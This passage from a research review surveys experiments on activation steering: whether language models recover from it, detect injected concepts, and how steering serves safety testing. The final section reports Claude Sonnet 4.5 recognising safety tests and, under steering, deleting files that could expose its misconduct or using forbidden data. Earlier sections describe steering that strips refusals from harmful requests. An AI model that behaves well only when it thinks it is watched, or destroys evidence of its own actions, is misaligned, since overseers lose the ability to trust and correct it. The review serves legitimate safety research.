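The researchers made the on-topic prefix as long as the model's own text after its restart. The prefix raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own text after a restart scored about 46 points above the baseline. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the quality after a correction, and the other half is, in their view, the main thing left to explain.

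The selection of episodes probably inflates this second half. The sample included an episode only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the 54.5 is an average over successes. The other two scores come from newly generated text, whether good or bad.

In the main experiment, about 51% of restarts improved the answer. If these scored 54.5 and the failed restarts scored 8.7, the same as steered text with no prefix, the average over all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as the 30.4 for the on-topic prefix. The failed restarts may well have scored higher than 8.7, which would leave some gap between restarts and the on-topic prefix. But the published comparison can't show that a restart does more than ordinary on-topic text.

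A fairer test would cut every restarted response, including the failures, just after the restart phrase and sample new steered continuations from there. Even if these did better than continuations from an ordinary on-topic prefix, the wording of the correction could be the reason. In the probability example, the model wrote that its earlier methods were not real, which explicitly identifies what to avoid. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility, and also suggest that restarting may activate other parts of the network or that the model may use the steering itself as information about what to suppress.

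### Making restarts rarer or more common

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for SAE latents involved in restarting by pairing each of the 70B model's ordinary answers with either the right question or a wrong one and comparing latent activity between the two. They found 26 latents whose activity differed and held them at zero during steering. As a control, they ablated sets of 26 random latents with similar activity.

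| Condition (Llama-3.3-70B, steered) | Responses with a restart | Responses that improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt asks the model to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Ablating the selected latents reduced restarts by 25% and left the quality of first attempts about the same, so these latents contribute to restarts, but their role is less clear. About half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. Their automatically generated labels range from hesitation markers to document formatting. The latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of a restarted response as in responses that stayed on topic from the start, and their activity began to fall before the restart phrase. This doesn't show that they triggered the restart, since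 off-topic text alone could raise their activity.

Three quarters of the restarts remained after the ablation. The 26 latents may be only part of the mechanism, or other parts of the network may have compensated for their loss, as backup heads do in GPT-2. In a check on 20 new questions, ablation also reduced successful restarts, but only from 12 to between 7 and 9 in about 240 responses, depending on which of the latents the researchers ablated.

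Prompting had a much larger effect. Restarts became more than four times as common when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. First attempts were no better, so the instruction didn't prevent the model from going off topic. The share of restarts that succeeded also stayed close to half. The instruction may have improved the model's monitoring or just made phrases like "wait" more likely. It also made the smaller models restart more often, though the share of improved responses in Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.4% to 2.2%, according to McKenzie and colleagues' project page.

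Training also affected attempts and success differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers that wandered off topic, admitted it, and then answered the question. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on the corrections, so that it wouldn't learn to wander. They mixed in ordinary answers in varying proportions and retuned the steering strength for each version. The more corrections the training data contained, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat.

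So the model learned to restart more often without getting better at it. This result comes from only one training method on one small model, which was trained without steering. A model trained to recover while being steered might learn more.

### Can models notice an injected concept?

Off-topic text can itself trigger a restart, so restarts don't show whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models could notice such changes. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that the researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry" to the model's activations. This vector was the model's activations on the chosen word minus its average activations on other words.

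A response counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could work out the answer from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

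Some failures look a lot like the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. In one, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported the injection. It seems to have noticed the word in its own output before it noticed the injection.

The explanation in the prompt also mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept. McKenzie and colleagues gave no such explanation in their main experiment, so the 20% is a poor estimate of how often a steered model would notice the steering while explaining how to fold a sheet.

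### Yes-bias and odd inputs

Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey found no such bias when asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that this bias explained all of the apparent detection in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. At one setting, where detection seemed to be 97% accurate, injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

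However, the same model could identify with up to 88% accuracy which of ten sentences had received the injection. A general bias towards answering "yes" can't produce that accuracy. The model could do this only when the injection was made in early layers.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses, and neither model reported one when there was none. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14%, and three quarters of its wrong answers were "apple", regardless of the injected concept. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

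Even these detection rates partly reflect a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often when asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At one of the better layers, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At the better layers, it reported injections more often than it made such claims, so the bias does not explain all of its reports.

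Lederman and Mahowald also stopped steering at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Detection rates hardly changed, although the model mentioned the concept much less often when the steering was applied at later layers. Since the words in the prompt were the same with and without steering, the model must have detected the disturbance from the cached states. Steering during the answer mostly helped the model say the right word.

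Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection is about the model's internal state. An odd prompt can put a model in an unusual state, just as steering can. The researchers added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often labelled these as injections, even when told to distinguish the effects of a prompt from those of an injection. A general response to anything unusual would explain this better than a specific sense of having been tampered with.

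### Where the signal comes from

Models can also detect disturbances that don't represent a concept. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences, either by zeroing random parts of them or by adding random noise. All eight models they tested identified the disturbed sentence with at least 80% accuracy at suitable strengths. The models still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

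Locating a disturbance may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to find which of nine sentences had been disturbed, using the model's activations at a later token. Very early in OLMo 3 32B's training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were right 90% of the time. The classifier scored 37% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score 11%. A strong injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network automatically, and the model apparently learns to report it later in training.

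*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. It reports that some features shortly after the injection respond to many different disturbances and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether it detects one. The base model said yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In OLMo, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared with direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse responses.

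The same work suggests that models hold more information about an injection than they report. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false reports from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied an earlier injection, although its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of it, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false reports by 0.6 percentage points.

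### Detection does not bring resistance

A model that can detect steering might resist it better. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this by fine-tuning seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5% on concepts absent from its training data, with no false reports.

They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Every model gave the wrong answer *more* often after learning to detect steering:

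| Model | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The experiment shows that a model can report steering reliably and still follow it. Rivera and Africa suggest that the detection signal leads to a verbal report but doesn't feed back into the computation that chooses the other words. The experiment doesn't show that noticing steering makes a model less able to resist it. At high strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave it. The fine-tuning also badly damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B agreed to 23% of harmful requests without any steering,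 up from 1%.

The models trained to detect steering recognized vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in training, but almost none that came from a sufficiently different method. They would therefore miss many kinds of steering.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain-related state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations where it formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

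Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that steering can influence later choices through the cached states alone. They had models read passages about two meaningless "zones" and steered them towards a positive or negative state during one of the passages. They then turned the steering off and had the models choose a zone. In five of seven models, the choice shifted in the direction of the steering, even though the text was identical across conditions.

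In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B was given tools to control its own steering. It was told that there was an "adjustment" to its internals, but not what the adjustment did. The model regularly removed steering towards negative states, more often when the steering was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random directions. This is a form of resistance, but it relied on a tool that switches the steering off, whereas Llama-3.3-70B had to get back to the question with the steering still on.

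### Are larger models harder to steer?

The largest model that McKenzie and colleagues tested had the highest restart rate, which suggests that size helps, but they say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B is more than three times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, yet both stayed below 1%, so the restart rate doesn't rise steadily with size in their data.

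The researchers also steered the two Llama models at different depths, 41% of the way through the layers of the 70B model and 59% of the way through those of the 8B model. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model partly because recovery was easier to interpret there, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. This choice could therefore explain some of the gap between the two models.

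Other studies measure how much steering changes a model's behaviour, whether or not the model restarts its answer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that refusal-related steering became less effective as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that a 70B Llama model reached the same peak effect as an 8B one, but needed stronger steering. The effect stopped growing at a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The 70B model also produced better text than the 8B model at high strengths.

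Comparing the models at one fixed strength would therefore make the larger one look resistant when it only needs stronger steering. The same multiplier can also have different effects in different models because their activations differ in size. Berg and Kaiser avoid this problem by setting the strength as a fraction of the typical length of each model's residual stream vectors.

In the fine-tuning study by Rivera and Africa, the original Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters gave the targeted wrong answer at similar rates, 24.2% and 21.2%. Weaker steering in large models can have a cause other than resistance. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering towards truthfulness worked poorly beyond 7 billion parameters because the larger models increasingly declined to comment. With a few example answers in the prompt, steering improved truthfulness at every size up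 to 65 billion.

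## Experiments that steer reasoning models through a chain of thought

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that reasoning models recover from steering more often than Llama-3.3-70B, which restarted its off-topic answers. They might do so because they have far more text in which to correct themselves. But steered reasoning models usually write reasoning that fits the steering. The effect tends to last as long as the steering does, and it can continue afterward through the text already written and perhaps through cached states.

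### Reasoning written before and during steering

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter R1 distilled model away from refusing 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They varied which reasoning text was in the model's context when it wrote its answer, and whether the steering was on.

| Reasoning text | Steering | Requests the model complied with |
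|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original | On | 39% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | 48% |

Yang and colleagues claim, based on the gap between 39% and 70%, that the chain of thought can "actively counteract" steering by partly rebuilding the refusal, but their design can't show this because the original reasoning was written in an earlier run without steering and so couldn't react to it. That reasoning presumably worked like any other argument for refusing in the model's context, which the steering had to outweigh. The reasoning could react to steering only when the model wrote it afresh under steering, and the model then complied more often than with no reasoning at all, so freely written reasoning added to the effect of the steering.

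The 70% is also hard to interpret because the comparison lacks a run with neither reasoning nor steering. The model refused all 100 requests after reasoning about them, but it might refuse fewer if it had to answer immediately. Skipping the reasoning could then account for part of the rise from 39% to 70%, regardless of the steering.

The last row isolates the effect of the text. An unsteered model read the rewritten reasoning and computed its own keys and values for it, so the earlier steering could affect the answer only through the words. About half of the effect remained. The other half required steering during the final run, which could have changed the answer directly or through the cached keys and values.

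In the same row, the model partly recovered once the steering stopped. It went back to refusing about half of the requests, although the reasoning in its context favoured complying. A steered chain of thought therefore strongly influences an unsteered model, but does not always determine whether it complies.

These differences are large enough to take seriously in a sample of 100, but they come from one small model and one answer per request. The automatic classifier that scored the answers matched human labels on 86% of 50 test responses and counted 16% of the refusals as compliance. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections, which the steered reasoning left out. They did not check this across all the samples or test whether removing the objections changes the outcome.

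### Steering a decision about tools

A model that can call external tools, such as a weather service, has to decide whether a request needs one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear classifier could predict this decision from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the classifier's AUC was above 0.9 on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

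To test whether this early signal influences the decision, they computed the model's average activations at that early point for examples with a tool call and for examples without one, and used the difference as a steering vector. They applied it to the prompt and to every generated token, steering towards a tool call on 100 examples where the model normally made none, and away from a call on 100 examples where it normally made one. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength, with the length of the steered reasoning as a multiple of its normal length.

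| Model and benchmark | Push | Decisions changed | Length if changed | Length if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from a tool | 49% | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards a tool | 62% | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from a tool | 26% | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards a tool | 53% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from a tool | 11% | 1.51 | 0.95 |
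| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards a tool | 21% | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from a tool | 58% | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards a tool | 79% | 1.34 | 1.16 |

(The lengths in the first row assume 45 changed decisions rather than 49. The paper gives both counts.)

Slightly more than half of all the decisions stayed the same, but most of these cases don't look like recovery, because the steering apparently had little effect. Two other language models compared each steered response with the normal one and sorted the differences into six categories. They chose the same category for 353 of the cases where the decision didn't change, and in 239 of those they found no meaningful difference in the reasoning either.

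The best candidates for recovery are another 104 cases, in which the steered model hedged and reconsidered much more than usual but still made its original choice. For example, when Qwen3-4B kept a tool call on When2Call despite the steering, its reasoning was more than twice as long as normal. But longer reasoning is weak evidence of recovery, because the same steering on BFCL lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by almost 80% whether or not the decision changed.

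The decisions that changed may also have been less certain. In all eight rows, the model's normal reasoning was longer on examples where the decision later changed than on those where it didn't, often at least twice as long.

When steering towards a tool call changed the model's decision, the model nearly always wrote a justification for it. The judges agreed on 161 such cases, and in 156 of them the model either invented facts or intentions to support the call, or acknowledged a good reason against it and then dismissed that reason. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally replies that it can't play music. Under steering, it noted that the request wasn't about volume, reasoned that the user must have meant the tool, and set the volume to 100.

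Steering the model away from a tool produced more visible wavering. In 61 of the 88 changed decisions on which the judges agreed, the model re-evaluated repeatedly or switched direction partway through. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally calls the search tool immediately. The steered model went back and forth over whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and then asked the user for more details. Its reasoning contained "wait" and "hmm", as it might when correcting a mistake, but here the reconsideration led it away from the right action.

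Qwen3-4B can also answer without a chain of thought, so steering can be compared with and without reasoning. At the highest strength, steering towards a tool changed 62% and 53% of decisions on the two benchmarks with reasoning, and 29% and 27% without. Steering away from a tool changed 49% and 26% with reasoning, and 18% and 20% without. In the refusal experiment, compliance was also higher when the model reasoned under steering than when it answered at once. One likely cause is that steering acts at every token, so a chain of thought gives it hundreds more chances to influence the outcome.

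As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues took a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. It changed no decisions in either model. The flips therefore depend on the direction, and don't come from general disruption or from the randomness of generating a second response. (They describe adding this vector during generation, while the main vector also acted on the prompt, so the match may not be exact.)

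The paper's title suggests that models decide first and reason afterwards. The classifier results fit that, but the steering results are weaker evidence because the steering continued throughout the reasoning. Steering only before the first reasoning token would better test whether the early state determines the decision.

### Does continued steering wear off?

If reasoning models adapt to steering, its effect should shrink as the text gets longer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is unusual in measuring the effect by position. Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B away from doubting its own work, using a vector built with two models, one that translates activations into a written description and one that translates the description back into activations. Vitenko took descriptions of moments just before the model expressed doubt, edited them to predict the next step of the solution instead, and converted both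 versions back into activations. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

VERS adds this vector only at paragraph breaks, scaled to the same length as the activation it modifies. On the GSM8K test problems, it shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Vitenko used a closely related direction in an earlier test on 120 mostly easy problems and counted how many paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt.

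| Position of paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th to 15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th to 20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st to 30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Nothing suggests that the model adapted. A random vector of the same length hardly changed the amount of doubt, so the effect here also depends on the vector's direction. The last rows include only answers that ran that long, probably on harder problems.

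Starting the steering later also made little difference. In another test, steering from the first paragraph break cut token use by 48.6%, and steering that began after 1,024 tokens cut it by 44.2%. In the refusal experiment, normal reasoning before the steering did weaken its effect, but that reasoning already supported a particular outcome.

VERS applies its push about 36 times per answer, so the table doesn't show that the effect of a single push would last. A single push at a quarter of the usual strength, applied just before a paragraph that would have begun with "Wait", lowered the share of continuations that expressed doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%.

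The doubt count also misses any checking that the model does without the English phrases being counted, such as "Wait" and "Let me verify". On one geometry problem, the steered model still checked its result without using any of them. When Vitenko banned the common doubt words on the same problem, the model kept checking in Chinese. On hard competition problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its steered answers. The near-zero figures in the table therefore show that open English expressions of doubt stayed suppressed, but the model may have kept more of its checking than they suggest.

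Vitenko also steered larger models, mapping the direction into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters and tuning the strength for each. Expressions of doubt fell by 88% to 92% in all three. The largest model needed a vector one and a half times as long as its activations, twice the relative strength used for the other two. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. A loss of error correction would explain the drop, although Vitenko's tests don't rule out other kinds of harm.

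VERS is an unfavourable case for recovery because its vector suppresses the behaviour that a model would use to recover openly, much as subtracting a backtracking direction does. A model steered towards an unrelated topic keeps its tendency to express doubt and might return to its task more often. Only a separate test could show whether the position-by-position result also holds for such vectors.

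### Brief pushes with lasting effects

A model has a much better chance of returning to normal if steering stops early, but even then the effect can last. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the final token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, and compared this with steering every token. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer-formatting tasks. Brief steering often retained much of the control of continuous steering and did less damage to general abilities.

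Some of these results are easy to explain from the generated text. In one safety example, a push at the final prompt token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and a refusal naturally follows that word. The results on formatting tasks are more surprising. The model solved a maths problem, and the push targeted the format of the final answer, which comes after all the working. The push still influenced the format, even though the working need not mention it.

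Zhu and Zhu leave open whether an altered internal state or the generated text carried the effect that far. They could test this by pasting the steered model's reasoning into an unsteered run just before the final answer. If the format persisted, the text alone would be enough to carry the effect. They also chose the steering strength separately for each duration, so brief steering may have been stronger at each position than the continuous steering it matched.

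Steering a model at a single token can start a chain of thought. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer questions directly and boosted one or a few SAE latents at the first generated token only. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 88.8%, and its average output grew from 12 tokens to 53. Its opening words probably sustained the change, since a model that has started to write out a calculation will usually finish it. The benefit was smaller on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the same intervention raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and lowered it in some models.

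In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested a one-off edit on a task where the correct continuation is always known. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. At one of these written states, they changed the model's activations but not the written word, so that the activations encoded a different state from the one written.

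The models mostly computed from the activations. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the altered value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random directions. When the model continued writing on its own in the second version, it stayed on the altered branch in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. It did so less consistently in the first version.

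This is a clear failure to recover, because the correct state was still in the text and the model could have gone back to it. After the first step, the model had also written a state based on the altered value, so the error in later steps could come from the text as well as from the edited activations. However, the models had been trained on this kind of written record, and a general reasoning model may rely less on any one token.

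### How much do cached states carry?

The first-word swap in *Beyond the Opening* is the best evidence that cached states can matter over a long distance. In the 8B R1 distilled model, replacing a first word such as "Okay" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,348 tokens to 683, even though the 199 tokens between the first word and the remaining reasoning were identical.

The 10% of positions most sensitive to the first word accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference in the model's predictions. When *Beyond the Opening* blocked attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between chains beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%, depending on the model and dataset. Blocking it at every third position instead was less effective, though it affected more of the text.

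Vitenko reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the states that VERS edits. Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Immediately after a steered paragraph break, the probability of the token that the model had written typically differed between the two runs by a factor of several hundred. At all other tokens, the steering could act only through the cached states, and the median ratio of the two probabilities was 1.00, with 99.1% of the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

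The edited states therefore have almost no effect on a typical token. But the remaining 0.9% amounts to about 20 tokens per answer, and *Beyond the Opening* shows that a few sensitive positions can change the course of the reasoning.

The test also compares probabilities only for tokens that the model wrote. Suppose the cached states lower the probability of the written word "So" from 0.95 to 0.86 and raise that of "Wait" from 0.01 to 0.10. The ratio for "So" is about 0.9, which counts as almost no change, yet "Wait" has become ten times as likely. Letting the model continue the same text freely from edited and unedited states would show whether such differences matter.

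How much of the cache an intervention changes, and where, probably matters too. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding a steering direction to the cached values but not the keys shifted the output of two models without making it incoherent. Edits in the middle third of the layers produced nearly the whole effect.

Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for how far one strongly steered position can stand in for many weakly steered ones. Consider an attention head that gives position i a weight aᵢ before steering. Steering a whole set of positions at strength λ has roughly the same effect on the head's output as steering a single position j in that set at strength

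β = λ · (sum of aᵢ over the steered positions) / aⱼ

If the head attends equally to ten steered positions, steering only one of them requires ten times the strength. The rule assumes that steering doesn't change the attention weights much. Of the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried in OLMo 3 7B, the one the rule predicts gave the closest match.

The rule also suggests that the effect of brief steering will usually fade. A steered state influences a later token in proportion to the attention it receives, and its share of attention will usually fall as the text gets longer. An exception would be a position that the model keeps attending to, as the R1 distilled models seem to do with the first word of their reasoning.

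### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

The effect of a steering vector might also outlast the vector within a single forward pass. For example, early layers could turn the vector into a decision about what to do next, and that decision could remain even if the vector disappeared.

Shih and colleagues tested this on simple word tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense or translating a word into Spanish. They used vectors that make a model perform the task when the examples in its prompt have been scrambled. They added such a vector at an early layer and subtracted it some layers later. Anything the layers in between had computed from the vector stayed in the residual stream.

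In all 14 cases, across Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived subtraction ranged from 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 layers and from 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. The effect therefore depended on the vector remaining in the residual stream for most of the forward pass.

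If the same is true during a chain of thought, stopping the steering immediately removes the main way it affects the model, because the next token's residual stream no longer contains the vector. VERS is consistent with this, with a very large effect right after each push and almost none at a typical token elsewhere. The lasting effects of brief pushes would then have to come from the words the model wrote under steering, or from particular cached states that it continues to attend to.

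The test covers only short answers to word tasks, not reasoning, and it assumes that the vector is still intact when the researchers subtract it. If the layers in between had cancelled a fifth of the vector, as Patrawala and colleagues' work on neighbouring layers suggests they might, subtracting all of it would leave a fifth of it pushing in the opposite direction. That could hide a weak effect that had become independent. Any leftover would be large, because in the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct prompts.

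*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives related evidence from maths reasoning. Steering vectors trained at different layers improved performance by similar amounts, but as the change produced by an early vector passed through the network, it soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers. Similar improvements in the final answers can therefore come from different internal changes.

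### Ablation over a whole chain of thought

Few experiments disable parts of a reasoning model while it writes a full chain of thought. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. In the 1.5B R1 distilled model, they looked for attention heads whose activity distinguishes ordinary steps from steps such as verification and backtracking, and selected the 7% that distinguished them best. After each reasoning step, they subtracted from each selected head its average activity on steps such as verification and backtracking.

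In one example, the model took 17 steps without steering, 12 when the researchers suppressed these heads' signal, and 45 when they amplified it. It got the right answer each time. Across 100 problems, the model averaged about 23 steps without steering, and the number changed with the steering strength. Steering the 7% of heads that were worst at distinguishing the steps made little difference.

Their full method, CREST, removes the direction from the selected heads' activations after every step, so it repeatedly ablates one feature. At best, on a set of competition problems, it reduced the number of tokens by 37.6% and raised accuracy by 17.5%. Other heads evidently did not compensate fully, since the reasoning became shorter. They may have compensated partly, but Zhang and colleagues compare whole solutions, so their results cannot show whether the suppressed behaviour began to return later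 in the text.

Other ablation studies have the same limitation or a narrower scope:

- *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that zero-ablating a chosen set of heads lowered accuracy with a chain of thought from 65.6% to zero. Zero-ablating random heads also lowered it, to 37.5%, so much of the damage may have had nothing to do with the function of the chosen heads.
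- In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models counted items in a long text. With reasoning switched on, ablating the heads that find the next item caused more errors than ablating random heads in the same layers. The score covers one retrieval at a time.
- *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes ablating "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences, and measuring the effect on accuracy.
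- *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) includes ablations of 5 to 10 heads in Qwen3-8B, but only with the model's thinking mode switched off.
- He and colleagues suppressed the latents that trigger reasoning, and accuracy fell even when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

None of these experiments measures recovery. A score for the final answer doesn't show whether the model went wrong along the way and then corrected itself. VERS reports its effect at each position, but it counts expressions of doubt rather than progress on the task, and its steering never stops. None of the experiments steers a reasoning model for part of a chain of thought, switches the steering off, and measures how far the text has returned to normal after 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. How quickly reasoning models recover from steering, and how often they recover while it continues, therefore remain unknown.

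## Steering as a safety control over long reasoning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses steering when it tests new models for safety. In June 2026 it briefly listed steering among the methods it might use to limit a released model. If models recover from steering during long reasoning, both uses would be less reliable than short tests suggest.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

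A safety test often puts a model in an invented situation that gives it a chance to misbehave. Recent models frequently recognise such situations as tests and may behave well for that reason. Testers can try to check this by using steering to suppress the recognition and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on testing published with the model. They built some vectors from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Other vectors came from SAE latents, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". They then steered against one vector at a time. The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios, where a misaligned action is something like destroying evidence.

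| Scenarios | Mentioned being tested (unsteered) | Misaligned actions (unsteered) | Misaligned actions (steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypots" that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention testing less often. Ten random SAE latents had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions, which suggests that the direction matters. However, the random latents were a size-matched control only for the other SAE latents. The vectors from sentence pairs varied in size and had no such control.

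Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without it (about 11% of the honeypots). Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests.

In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. It refused to delete them without steering, but when steered, it did its routine work and then deleted them without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have damaged its reasoning. If steering damaged its reasoning, the deletion is weak evidence of what the model would do in a situation it believed to be real.

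The researchers also steered Sonnet 4.5 during 50 longer audits, in which another model conversed with it over several turns. They had to steer more weakly to keep the output coherent. This is a problem for long reasoning, because steering strong enough to work on a single response may do too much damage if sustained, while weaker steering is easier to outweigh. Several vectors still increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random latents. The concerning behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions. In one audit, the model wrote that it was violating a data policy and then used the forbidden data.

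### Stricter controls on a later model

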